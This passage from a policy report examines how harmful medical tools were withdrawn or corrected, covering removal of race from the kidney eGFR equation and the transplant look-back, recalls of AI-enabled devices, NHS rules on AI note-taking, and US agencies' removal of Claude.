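For a 59-year-old man with 3.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 18, so his waiting time can start. If he is recorded as Black, the result is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and his waiting time cannot start until his kidneys get worse.

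A study of 52,130 patients supports the idea that the multiplier caused delays. Hospitals put Black patients on the waiting list earlier when their records had coded them as non-Black (Healio, 2021).

### A recommendation, then a ban

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' professional body, set up a joint task force on the multiplier. In September 2021 the task force recommended a new equation that did not use race and called on laboratories to adopt it immediately.

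The developers of the 2021 equation did more than delete the multiplier. They fitted a new equation to patient data without using race, and this changed the other numbers in it. For the man in the example, the results are:

| Equation | Recorded as Black | Recorded as not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

A Black patient can now start waiting for a transplant earlier. Other patients' estimates of kidney function have gone up a little, so some fall to 20 slightly later than they would have under the old equation.

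The task force could only recommend the new equation, and each laboratory or hospital decided when to switch. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, which has the largest transplant centre in Illinois, stopped using race on 2 November 2021, less than two months after the report. This speed shows that the change was technically easy, but it is weak evidence about laboratories whose doctors opposed it. Some doctors did oppose it. In Oza (2026), *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, the kidney specialist Vanessa Grubbs called the argument over the equation "a really heated battle".

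The second route was compulsory but narrower. On 27 June 2022, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the US, voted to ban race-based estimates for transplant purposes. The ban took effect a month later. Hospitals hardly needed a transition period, because the substitute was free and used the same blood test. The ban did not cover drug doses or ordinary diagnosis, where the change still depended on laboratories and doctors.

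The network let hospitals use any equation without a race term, though the choice could matter. Another 2021 equation combines creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle. Research described in UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* found that racial differences in waiting time before dialysis persisted with the combined equation but not with the creatinine-only equation.

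Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the ban with the two years after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates registered before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Black candidates whose waiting time began with dialysis | 63.1% | 51.7% |
| Black recipients who got their kidney before starting dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
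| Share of all kidney transplants that went to Black recipients | 28.4% | 30.2% |

These changes are in the direction the network wanted. Some of them must come from the search for past errors that began six months after the ban, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the search from those of the ban.

### Accuracy, drug doses and donors

The main scientific objection to removing the multiplier was that it corrected for a real difference. In the studies behind the old equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function. Removing race from a creatinine equation therefore shifts error between groups but does not eliminate it. On average, the 2021 equation slightly underestimates Black patients' kidney function and slightly overestimates everyone else's.

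Supporters of the change replied that the early studies had included few Black patients, and that a yes-or-no question about race is a poor guide to a person's muscle mass or ancestry. Both sides had a point, because an average difference between two groups can be real and still give the wrong answer for many people in them. The direction of the error also matters. If a doctor thinks that failing kidneys are healthy, the patient may miss treatment that could have slowed the disease, while the opposite mistake often leads to further tests.

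Lower estimates do have a drawback when doctors choose drugs. Under the label for metformin, the most common diabetes drug, patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take it. A 59-year-old Black man whose old estimate was 31 now has one of about 29, so he could lose a drug that suits him. Other patients' estimates have risen, so a few of them may get doses that are too high.

But many drug labels set doses with an older formula that never had a race term, so the change did not affect them. Where a small error could be dangerous, as in some chemotherapy, doctors can also add a cystatin C test or measure kidney function directly, but only if the hospital offers those tests and the doctor thinks to order them.

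Critics also feared that hospitals would turn away Black people who wanted to donate a kidney to a relative, because their estimated kidney function would look too low. Hospitals have to test a living donor's kidneys more directly before accepting the donor, so a low estimate alone should not rule anyone out, though it could discourage someone at the first appointment. Overestimating a donor's kidney function is also dangerous, because the donor has to live with the remaining kidney.

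### How the look-back worked

The 2022 ban applied only to new calculations, so Black candidates already on the list kept starting dates that the old multiplier might have delayed by years. OPTN's board unanimously approved a review of those dates on 5 December 2022, and the review began a month later.

The network had first proposed to make it voluntary, fearing that hospitals with long lists would object to the work. Most people who commented wanted it to be compulsory, because otherwise a patient's chance of a correction would depend on which hospital had registered them. The network agreed and gave hospitals a year. It thought six months too short for the work and anything over a year too long for the patients. The process had five steps:

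1. The hospital told all its kidney candidates, of every race, that the review was happening.
2. Staff took the candidates registered as Black and searched for an old blood test that gave an eGFR above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it.
3. The hospital sent the evidence to OPTN with a doctor's signature. It could be a laboratory report showing both results, or an old result and a new calculation without race.
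4. OPTN checked the evidence and moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of the test.
5. The hospital told all candidates whether they qualified, and certified by 3 January 2024 that it had finished.

A test would count if removing the multiplier lowered the estimate from 22 to 19, but not if it lowered it from 14 to 11, because the patient was already below 20 with the multiplier. The network considered giving every affected patient the same amount of waiting time, which would have required much less searching, but rejected this because the delays varied so much. According to Good Morning America, one patient, Evans, learned that her waiting time would start in 2015 instead of April 2019.

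The look-back could credit patients with more time than the multiplier had delayed them, because it could count time before a hospital registered them. Normally, waiting time based on eGFR cannot start before registration, however low earlier results were. Suppose a woman's eGFR in March 2018 was 22 with the multiplier and 19 without it, her adjusted result fell to 20 that September, and a hospital registered her in March 2020. The multiplier kept her above the qualifying limit of 20 for six months, but she would get two years of credit.

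This may help explain why the credits were larger than some researchers had expected. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* describes an estimate, based on how fast patients' kidneys declined, that the multiplier delayed eligibility by a median of six months. The median credit was 1.7 years. (Obayemi and colleagues cite another model that predicted a delay of 1.9 years.)

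Some committee members objected that late referral affects patients of every race, and wanted to leave out people whose waiting time had begun with dialysis. Others answered that the multiplier could cause late referral, since a doctor who sees a result of 22 has less reason to send the patient to a transplant centre. Nobody can know when each patient would have registered without the multiplier. The network resolved the doubt in favour of the people the old rule had disadvantaged, but required evidence that the multiplier had made a difference on at least one test.

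The correction also had to use race, because laboratories had applied the multiplier only to patients recorded as Black. A patient of mixed background could miss the correction if a previous laboratory had applied the multiplier but their hospital later registered them under another category.

### Who gained

Halfway through the year, OPTN had completed 6,103 corrections, but only 12 of 232 transplant programmes had certified that they had finished (OPTN, 2023). By the deadline, all 230 active programmes had done so. Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counted 13,528 patients with corrected waiting times, of whom 2,709 had already received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living one. A quarter of the corrections added more than 2.9 years, and the largest added 21 years.

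The look-back continues, because hospitals must still check every newly registered patient. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a total of 51,061 years of credit. About 35 percent of them, or 7,484, had received a kidney. Many would have had a transplant anyway, so the figure does not measure the credit's effect.

Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues tried to measure that in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the main results. The study used national records for 181,314 adults on the waiting list, 56,344 of them Black. It covered January 2022 to June 2025 and used an interrupted time series, as in the co-proxamol research, to compare transplant rates before and after the look-back began.

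Among Black candidates, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the rise levelled off because the policy was a one-time correction of past harm. This plausibly explains a short-term effect, but probably not the decline, since the rate among other candidates fell at the same pace.

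Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, after following 166,099 adult candidates over 28 months. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Two of the researchers, Howell and Poff, also wrote OPTN's reports on the policy.

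It is less clear whether the look-back saved lives. Obayemi and colleagues write that it "undoubtedly" did, citing the poor survival of people on dialysis. But Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in the change in waiting-list deaths. Li found that the death rate fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates and from 6.35 to 5.17 among white candidates. An earlier transplant very likely helps the person who gets it, but the effect on total deaths depends on what happens to whoever would otherwise have had that kidney.

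### Did other candidates lose out?

In Khazanchi and colleagues' study, the transplant rate among non-Black candidates did not change significantly after the look-back. Some harm to other patients had seemed inevitable, because moving one person up a queue moves others down. According to Oza, a commentary published with the study concluded that the evidence was "debunking faulty zero-sum concerns".

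That conclusion is too strong because, as Khazanchi cautioned, the result might reflect a growing supply of kidneys. American surgeons performed a record 28,142 kidney transplants in 2023, largely because more kidneys came from deceased donors, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025). Without the look-back, some of the extra kidneys would have gone to other candidates.

There were about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so if every extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for someone else, the rate among the others would have fallen by roughly 5.3 ÷ 2.2, or 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The study's confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7. One-for-one displacement therefore looks unlikely, but the interval includes a fall up to three-quarters as large.

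The better defence of the look-back is that some candidates were ahead in the queue only because the multiplier had held someone else back, so correcting the order takes away a place they would not otherwise have had. This defence is weaker where a credit exceeds the delay the multiplier caused.

### Patients without the records

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Oza gives 27 percent for the national study. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, cites a study by Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado, which found that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year. Many of the rest had no claim because the multiplier had never kept their estimated kidney function above 20, but others may have had a good claim that they couldn't prove.

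Obayemi and colleagues looked at what happened to 274 Black patients whom Northwestern reviewed:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record found | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 104 patients without a record are the most troubling group. Some may never have had a qualifying test, but many people with kidney disease have blood tests in emergency departments, family doctors' surgeries and commercial laboratories, and transplant hospitals often cannot see those results. The patients who missed out were more likely to have only recent tests from dialysis, taken after their kidneys had failed.

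The look-back therefore worked best for people who had seen doctors regularly. Patients who first learned of their disease when they arrived at hospital with kidney failure had no earlier test results to find, even if they had gone untested because of poor access to care. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy might be making some inequities "a little bit worse" for this reason. Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients find old results and giving patients a script for requesting them.

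The share of patients who received credit also varied between hospitals. Schold suggests that some hospitals may have been better at finding records, or may have had more patients who qualified. The network cannot easily tell which, because in 2022 it decided not to require each hospital to submit a list of every Black candidate, marked eligible or not. Its working group had first wanted these lists, but requiring them would have meant another public consultation and a delayed start. Instead, every hospital signed a statement that the work was complete, including those that had searched only their own files.

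The network has since tightened the rules. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), hospitals must now record which sources they search and what they find, and tell patients the outcome of an application within ten business days. Within a year, they must also tell everyone registered since 4 January 2024 whether they qualify. Several of the network's committees opposed this last requirement because it would burden staff, but its minority affairs committee decided that patients' right to know outweighed the work. The changes took effect on 10 September 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

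The look-back gave patients more waiting time, which doesn't help those who had already had a late transplant or the families of those who died before the correction. Some patients have sued. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran proceed with a discrimination suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the organisation that ran the transplant network, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. The same month, another federal judge was considering whether a suit against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital could proceed as a class action on behalf of patients nationwide, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

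## AI tools recalled or switched off in health care

Hospitals could replace the race-adjusted kidney equation without its developers' help, because any laboratory can change a formula. But an AI tool usually depends on its supplier, which may be able to correct it or switch it off for every user at once. US device recalls provide the fullest record of problems with such tools, though most of the recalled products are machines that include some AI.

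### The US recall record

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices includes software for finding disease in medical images, as well as scanners, heart monitors and radiotherapy systems that use AI for some functions. Nearly all reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without having to test it on patients.

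Several research groups have checked this list against recall records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers devices cleared by July 2023. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) covers those authorised by March 2024. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) compiles a list up to the end of August 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses that list to study what predicted recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues) reports the highest count.

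| Study | Devices | Devices recalled | Recalls counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | – | 162 |
| Windecker and colleagues; Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

Roughly one device in twenty had therefore been recalled by late 2024. Lee and colleagues found many more recalled devices than Windecker and colleagues did, probably more because of the timing and method of the searches than the length of the lists. Lee and colleagues searched the recall database in November 2024, while Ren and colleagues stopped counting at the end of August. The longer list does not explain the difference, because it has 47 more devices and 17 more recalled ones. If the lists otherwise matched, over a third of the extra devices would have had recalls, compared with about one in twenty overall.

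The recall totals also depend on the counting rule. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall with a device, so one recall that covered three scanners would count three times. In Lin and colleagues' data, four products accounted for almost half of the 113 recalls, and one of those products accounted for 27.

The simple percentages understate the risk of recall over a device's life, because many of the listed devices were new and had had little time to be recalled. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how long devices went without a recall. They found that 3.4 percent were recalled within a year of clearance, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five.

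Their best-known figure is that 43 percent of recall events (79 of 182) came within a year of clearance, which does not mean that 43 percent of devices failed in their first year. The estimated risk of recall was about twice as high in the first year as in each of the next two. By the time a hospital has built its routines around a device, the period of highest recall risk may be over, at least if the manufacturer has not changed the software much since.

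### What predicted a recall

The best predictor was hardware. Ren and colleagues report recalls for 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a physical device, but for only 2.1 percent of standalone software (14 of 664 products). After they allowed for other differences, the combined products still had about 4.5 times the rate of recall, with a 95% credible interval of 1.9 to 10.7. (A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model.)

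Many of these recalls had little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' examples include a probe handle that could crack, a scanner with a faulty locking mechanism, and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head. Only a few examples concern the accuracy of an algorithm's results.

Devices without a clinical performance study also seemed more likely to be recalled, though how much more likely is uncertain. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of devices without such a study and 2.6 percent of devices with one. But in their model of a typical radiology product with both hardware and software, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely. Much of the raw difference may therefore come from other features of the devices.

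Lee and colleagues found a stronger link. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). They suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly, but their analysis did not adjust for whether a product included hardware. Large public companies make many of the scanners on the list, and a company with more machines in use has more chances to discover a fault. Both could explain part of the link.

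Reports of problems also predicted recalls, but they are less useful for prediction than they appear. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in use, such as staff using the software in ways its maker had not expected, and about a third of the 41 devices with European safety notices. A European notice often covers the same corrective action as the American recall, so it is more like a second record of the recall than an early warning.

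### Updates and removals

The recall studies do not separate software updates from removals, so they cannot show how often an AI tool left clinical use. After an update, hospitals may have kept using many of the 43 recalled devices in Windecker and colleagues' summary table. The table could give the impression that hospitals had lost all 43, because it contrasts them with 860 "available for clinical use".

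The reasons for the recalls suggest that updates were common. Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of 113 recalls, or 75 percent, to software problems such as lost scans, wrong doses and images shown under the wrong patient's name. Chen and colleagues put the software share at 46 percent, but they used the cause recorded in FDA data, and manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the 162 recalls they studied. Without those 37, the share rises to 60 percent. Among all devices with 510(k) clearance, software caused only 9 percent of recalls.

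Manufacturers can often correct faults like these without removing the product from use, but the work may be slow. Lee and colleagues found that 59 percent of the recalls were still open when they checked, and 20 had been open for more than three years. They left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so the low recall rate for standalone software may partly reflect problems fixed this way.

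One recall in Lin and colleagues' data concerns heart monitoring software. After a partial electrical reset, it could no longer detect or report an abnormally slow heartbeat or a pause between beats. Either can cause fainting and may mean the patient needs a pacemaker.

The fault is dangerous because a doctor who receives no alerts may assume the patient's heart is fine. A patient without a monitor would get no alerts either, but the doctor would know to check for slow heartbeats and pauses in another way. For those problems, a monitor with this fault can be worse than none. If it still detects other abnormal rhythms, though, switching it off would leave the patient without that monitoring.

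The best response depends on whether the manufacturer can tell which monitors have reset. If it can, doctors can arrange other tests for those patients and continue monitoring everyone else as usual while engineers prepare a correction. Otherwise, doctors have to check every patient who has that model.

The manufacturer of another product recalled it for a fault closer to the AI itself. The software had low sensitivity, meaning that it missed too many cases, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. An update helps only if the company has a more accurate version ready. Until then, the alternative is usually a doctor working without the software. A weak tool may still find a few cases that doctors would have missed if they examine every case carefully, but it may cause them to miss cases they would once have caught if they have come to skip whatever it does not flag.

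Regulators seldom have the evidence to tell which of these is happening. Lin and colleagues found that FDA summaries reported patient outcomes for only 3 of the 691 devices and cited a randomised trial for only 6. For nearly all the others, the summaries don't directly measure how much patients gained from the device, or therefore how much they would lose if it were withdrawn.

### Who can order a withdrawal

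As of December 2026, authorities in the US, the EU and the UK can order a medical device off the market, including one that is only software. The FDA last ordered a device recall in 1992, and its list of AI devices begins in 1995, so it has never ordered the recall of a device on the list.

American officials do not have to weigh the harm of removing a device until the recall stage, which comes after the order to stop distributing and using it. That sequence suits equipment that stays in the hospital after sales stop. But if software runs on the manufacturer's servers, an order to stop distributing it could in practice switch it off everywhere before officials have to weigh that harm.

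Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, national authorities that find an unacceptable risk must require the manufacturer to correct it. If the manufacturer does not do so in time, the authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall the device. In the UK, the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets authorities issue notices to suspend the supply of a device or restrict its availability for safety reasons.

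The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Authorities can still withdraw a dangerous device under the older regulation.

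A health regulator can stop a medical product built on a general-purpose AI model, but device law does not normally cover the model itself, which stays available for other uses. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

A US government restriction has already led a company to take such models offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic, because of cybersecurity concerns. According to Newsday, Anthropic said this forced it to take both down immediately for all users. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of government-approved US organisations.

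Both models were days old when they went offline, so few clinical products can have depended on them. If an older model went offline, every medical product built on it could stop working at once, unless the product's maker had a substitute ready. This could happen even if no health regulator had found anything wrong with the products.

### AI note-taking in England

In England, the rules for AI tools that the NHS calls ambient voice technology changed several times in little more than a year. These widely promoted tools record and transcribe a consultation, then draft a note or letter for the clinician to check.

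In April 2025, NHS England, which runs England's health service, published guidance encouraging organisations to use note-taking tools that were safe and backed by evidence. Two months later it told them to stop using many of the tools on sale. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, ordered NHS bodies to immediately "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). He warned of data breaches, financial exposure and risks to clinical safety.

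SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs, said the order meant that any tool that summarised consultations needed at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk class. Practices also had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment before using a tool. If a practice used a non-compliant tool, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable.

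The order had no transition period, and small practices were poorly equipped to follow it. Each deployment needed a trained clinical safety officer, and the committees thought it unrealistic for every practice to have one. They recommended that practices ask their local NHS board to fund a shared officer, but many boards could not yet reliably provide that kind of help. A GP who already had a note-taking tool therefore had to prove that it was compliant, often without expert advice, or go back to typing notes.

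A national registry of suppliers might have made this much easier, but it came seven months after the order. In October 2025, NHS England invited suppliers with Class 1 status and a current NHS technology assessment to join, according to the NHS's *Latest news* (2026). The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, and NHS England was again urging organisations to use the technology.

NHS England's announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), cited a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. Clinicians using the AI notetaking tool spent 23.5 percent more time interacting directly with patients, although appointments were 8.2 percent shorter. Emergency departments saw 13.4 percent more patients per shift. NHS England sponsored the study, and results from sites that chose to try a new tool may not apply elsewhere.

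If the emergency figure is right, a department that had planned its staffing around the faster pace would see about 12 percent fewer patients per shift once the tool was withdrawn (1 − 1 ÷ 1.134). The drop could be larger at first if clinicians were out of practice at writing their own notes.

The registry is limited evidence of compliance because suppliers certify themselves. Nineteen companies have said they meet the standards, and each NHS body must still make its own checks before buying. The registry also lists only suppliers, so it doesn't show how many hospitals and practices stopped using other tools after the June order.

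The device requirement changed on 29 July 2026. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains which tools count as medical devices, and a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), summarises the result. Tools meant to support diagnosis or treatment, or to take clinical actions automatically, are devices, but some tools meant only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not.

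Thirteen months earlier, NHS England had told practices to stop using any summarising tool without device status. That was one of the order's clearest tests, but it did not last, so some practices may have given up a tool because it lacked a status it turned out not to need. The order was not necessarily wrong, because such a tool could still have failed the other safety and data checks.

The July letter, which sets no deadline, tells NHS organisations to check what their tool can do and make sure it has device certification where the law requires it. It also says they should buy tools that connect to their electronic patient records. Boards should, according to the letter, check that clinicians review every output before relying on it, staff have training, and people know how to report incidents.

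Two of the letter's requests could matter a great deal if a tool is later withdrawn. It asks organisations to review any change in what a tool does, because an update that adds diagnostic suggestions could turn an ordinary product into a medical device. If the tool lacked the right certification, a hospital might then have to stop using it, even though it was lawful before the update. The letter also asks that contracts give the buyer rights to monitor performance and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

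According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates objected that the new position relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians argued that regulators might treat similar tools differently because of how their makers market them (RCP, 2026). The MHRA answers that a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device.

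The critics are right that the line is hard to draw. A summary that leaves out a patient's chest pain can mislead the next doctor as badly as a wrong diagnostic suggestion. But Class 1 status would have been a modest safeguard, since manufacturers of most Class 1 devices assess their own compliance. The bigger loss may be the MHRA's power to suspend or restrict a dangerous device. For a tool that is not a device, hospitals have to rely more on their contracts.

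### The removal of Claude from US government systems

In February 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI models, over a dispute about military use. The health department acted within hours, while the Pentagon had six months to comply. The dispute was not about Claude's performance in health work, so the case is mainly useful as evidence of how quickly agencies can stop using an AI tool.

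The Pentagon wanted to be able to use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views and had never raised concerns about Claude's security or competence.

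Trump announced the order on social media on 27 February, but the deadline for agencies to comply was unclear. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* reported that most agencies had to stop immediately and that the Pentagon had six months. But at least one civilian agency, NASA, believed it had longer and told reporters that it would meet a "six-month phase out requirement". Nearly three weeks after the announcement, some agencies had still received no formal guidance, according to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026).

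The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went ahead with the shutdown without waiting for guidance. It had offered both Claude and ChatGPT to all its staff only the previous December (FedScoop, 2025). Its AI leaders learned of the shutdown less than an hour after Trump's post, and thousands of employees had a few hours to save their work. One agency leader told The Hill that people lost chats and coding projects, and that "there was no spin-down time".

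Staff could still use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini but disagreed about how good these substitutes were. The HHS leader thought equivalent tools existed and objected mainly to the lost work. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, an employee of the FDA, which is part of HHS, said that nothing could replace Claude for serious scientific work such as reviewing studies. The FDA had spent a year training reviewers to use such tools, and the employee expected the decision to "wipe out 18 months of efforts". Both spoke anonymously, and neither described harm to patients.

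The FDA made a more gradual switch. Its own AI platform, Elsa, kept Claude for a time after HHS had closed the department-wide service. Staff were notified that Gemini would become the main model and encouraged to try it while both were available. They could compare the two on real work before losing Claude, unlike staff who had used Claude only through the department-wide service.

Elsewhere, the difficulty of switching depended on how people used Claude and whether another model was already in place. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes several examples:

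| Agency | Use of Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved to other tools "easily", according to a spokesman |
| State Department | One of several models in an internal chatbot | Prepared to remove Claude from the chatbot |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one of them planned | Planned to use the six months; no clear alternative model |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and summaries, still on trial | Stopped with no expected effect on its work |

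Agencies could not easily tell how much they depended on Claude. About half of the 20 agency inventories that FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but this was probably an undercount, because other companies had built Claude into their own products. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used it for cybersecurity through another supplier's product. After cutting off its main Claude service, HHS told its divisions' information chiefs to start identifying dependencies and possible alternatives, planning that would have been more useful before the shutdown.

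The Pentagon had more time partly because Claude was already part of its classified systems. Installing a different model is quick, according to a source quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the replacement must pass security reviews, and staff have to disconnect Claude from each system separately.

People also have to learn how the new model fails. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that staff used to checking for Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different mistakes of its replacement. Those with the most elaborate ways of working with Claude would have the most to relearn. This is only a prediction, but it applies equally to a clinician whose software switches models overnight. A transition period that allows time only for installation may therefore be too short.

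Courts have ruled differently on different parts of the dispute. On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the Pentagon's two supply chain designations. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also ruled for the company in a challenge to final orders by eight other agencies to stop using its products (MeriTalk, 2026).

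The Pentagon's second designation rests on a different law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

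That request was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

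## Which mechanisms limited harm

The US health department gave its staff a few hours to stop using Claude, while American owners of PCB transformers still have no deadline almost 50 years after the ban. The table lists the rules in each case and what happened afterwards. It also includes two drugs that left the market with no transition period: rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth.

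In the last column, "strong" means researchers had a comparison group or projected an earlier trend. "Moderate" means they compared measurements before and after, and "weak" means there are only counts, reports or interviews.

| Case | New users | Existing users | Substitute ready? | Did exceptions expire? | Measured result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol, UK | Barred from 2005 | Up to three years to switch | For most | No, unlicensed supply continues | About 500 fewer suicides in six years | Strong on deaths, none on pain |
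| Co-proxamol, Ireland | Barred from 2006 | Same date | For most | None reported | Overdoses with the drug down 84% | Moderate |
| Alosetron | Severe cases only, from 2002 | Same, after two years without it | Not for severe cases | Programme ended in 2023 | No operations or deaths in cases reported to 2008 | Weak |
| Natalizumab | Registered patients only, from 2006 | Same, after 16 months without it | Partly | No fixed end | Two risk factors found; overall PML rate fell slowly | Strong on who is at risk, weak on cases prevented |
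| Rosiglitazone, US | Registered patients only, from 2010 | Same | Yes | Restrictions ended by 2015 | Use fell to a few thousand patients | Weak |
| Clozapine, US | Recent blood count required | Same | Often not | Requirement ended in 2025 | Effect on patients unknown | Weak |
| Philips machines | Few new machines | Told to stop (US) or see a doctor (Australia) | Too few | US registration closed in 2024 | Use down 1.3 hours a night in one Australian group | Moderate |
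| HVAD | Barred from 2021, except in emergencies | Kept their pumps | For most adults | Emergency exception limited by stock | 1,023 people still had one in January 2026 | Weak |
| CFC albuterol inhalers, US | Allowed until the end of 2008 | Same | Yes | Yes | Use down about 1 point in insured adults; no measured rise in hospital visits | Strong for insured patients, none for uninsured |
| Primatene Mist | Allowed until the end of 2011 | Same | No | Yes | Almost seven years with no over-the-counter asthma inhaler | None on health |
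| Methyl bromide, developed countries | Critical uses only, from 2005 | Same | Varied | Yes, every year | Approved amount fell from 16,050 tonnes to 4 | Moderate |
| PCB transformers, US | Barred from 1979 | Kept for the equipment's life | Yes | No | Amount left unknown | Weak |
| PCBs, Toronto and Czechia | Barred | Deadlines of 2009 and 2010 | Yes | Yes | Stock down about 99% | Moderate |
| Race-adjusted kidney equation | Barred for transplants from 2022 | Waiting times corrected from 2023 | Yes | Corrections continue | Black candidates' transplant rate up 5.3 per 1,000 listings | Strong |
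| AI note-taking tools, England | Non-compliant tools barred in 2025 | Same | Varied | Device rule narrowed in 2026 | Effect unknown | None |
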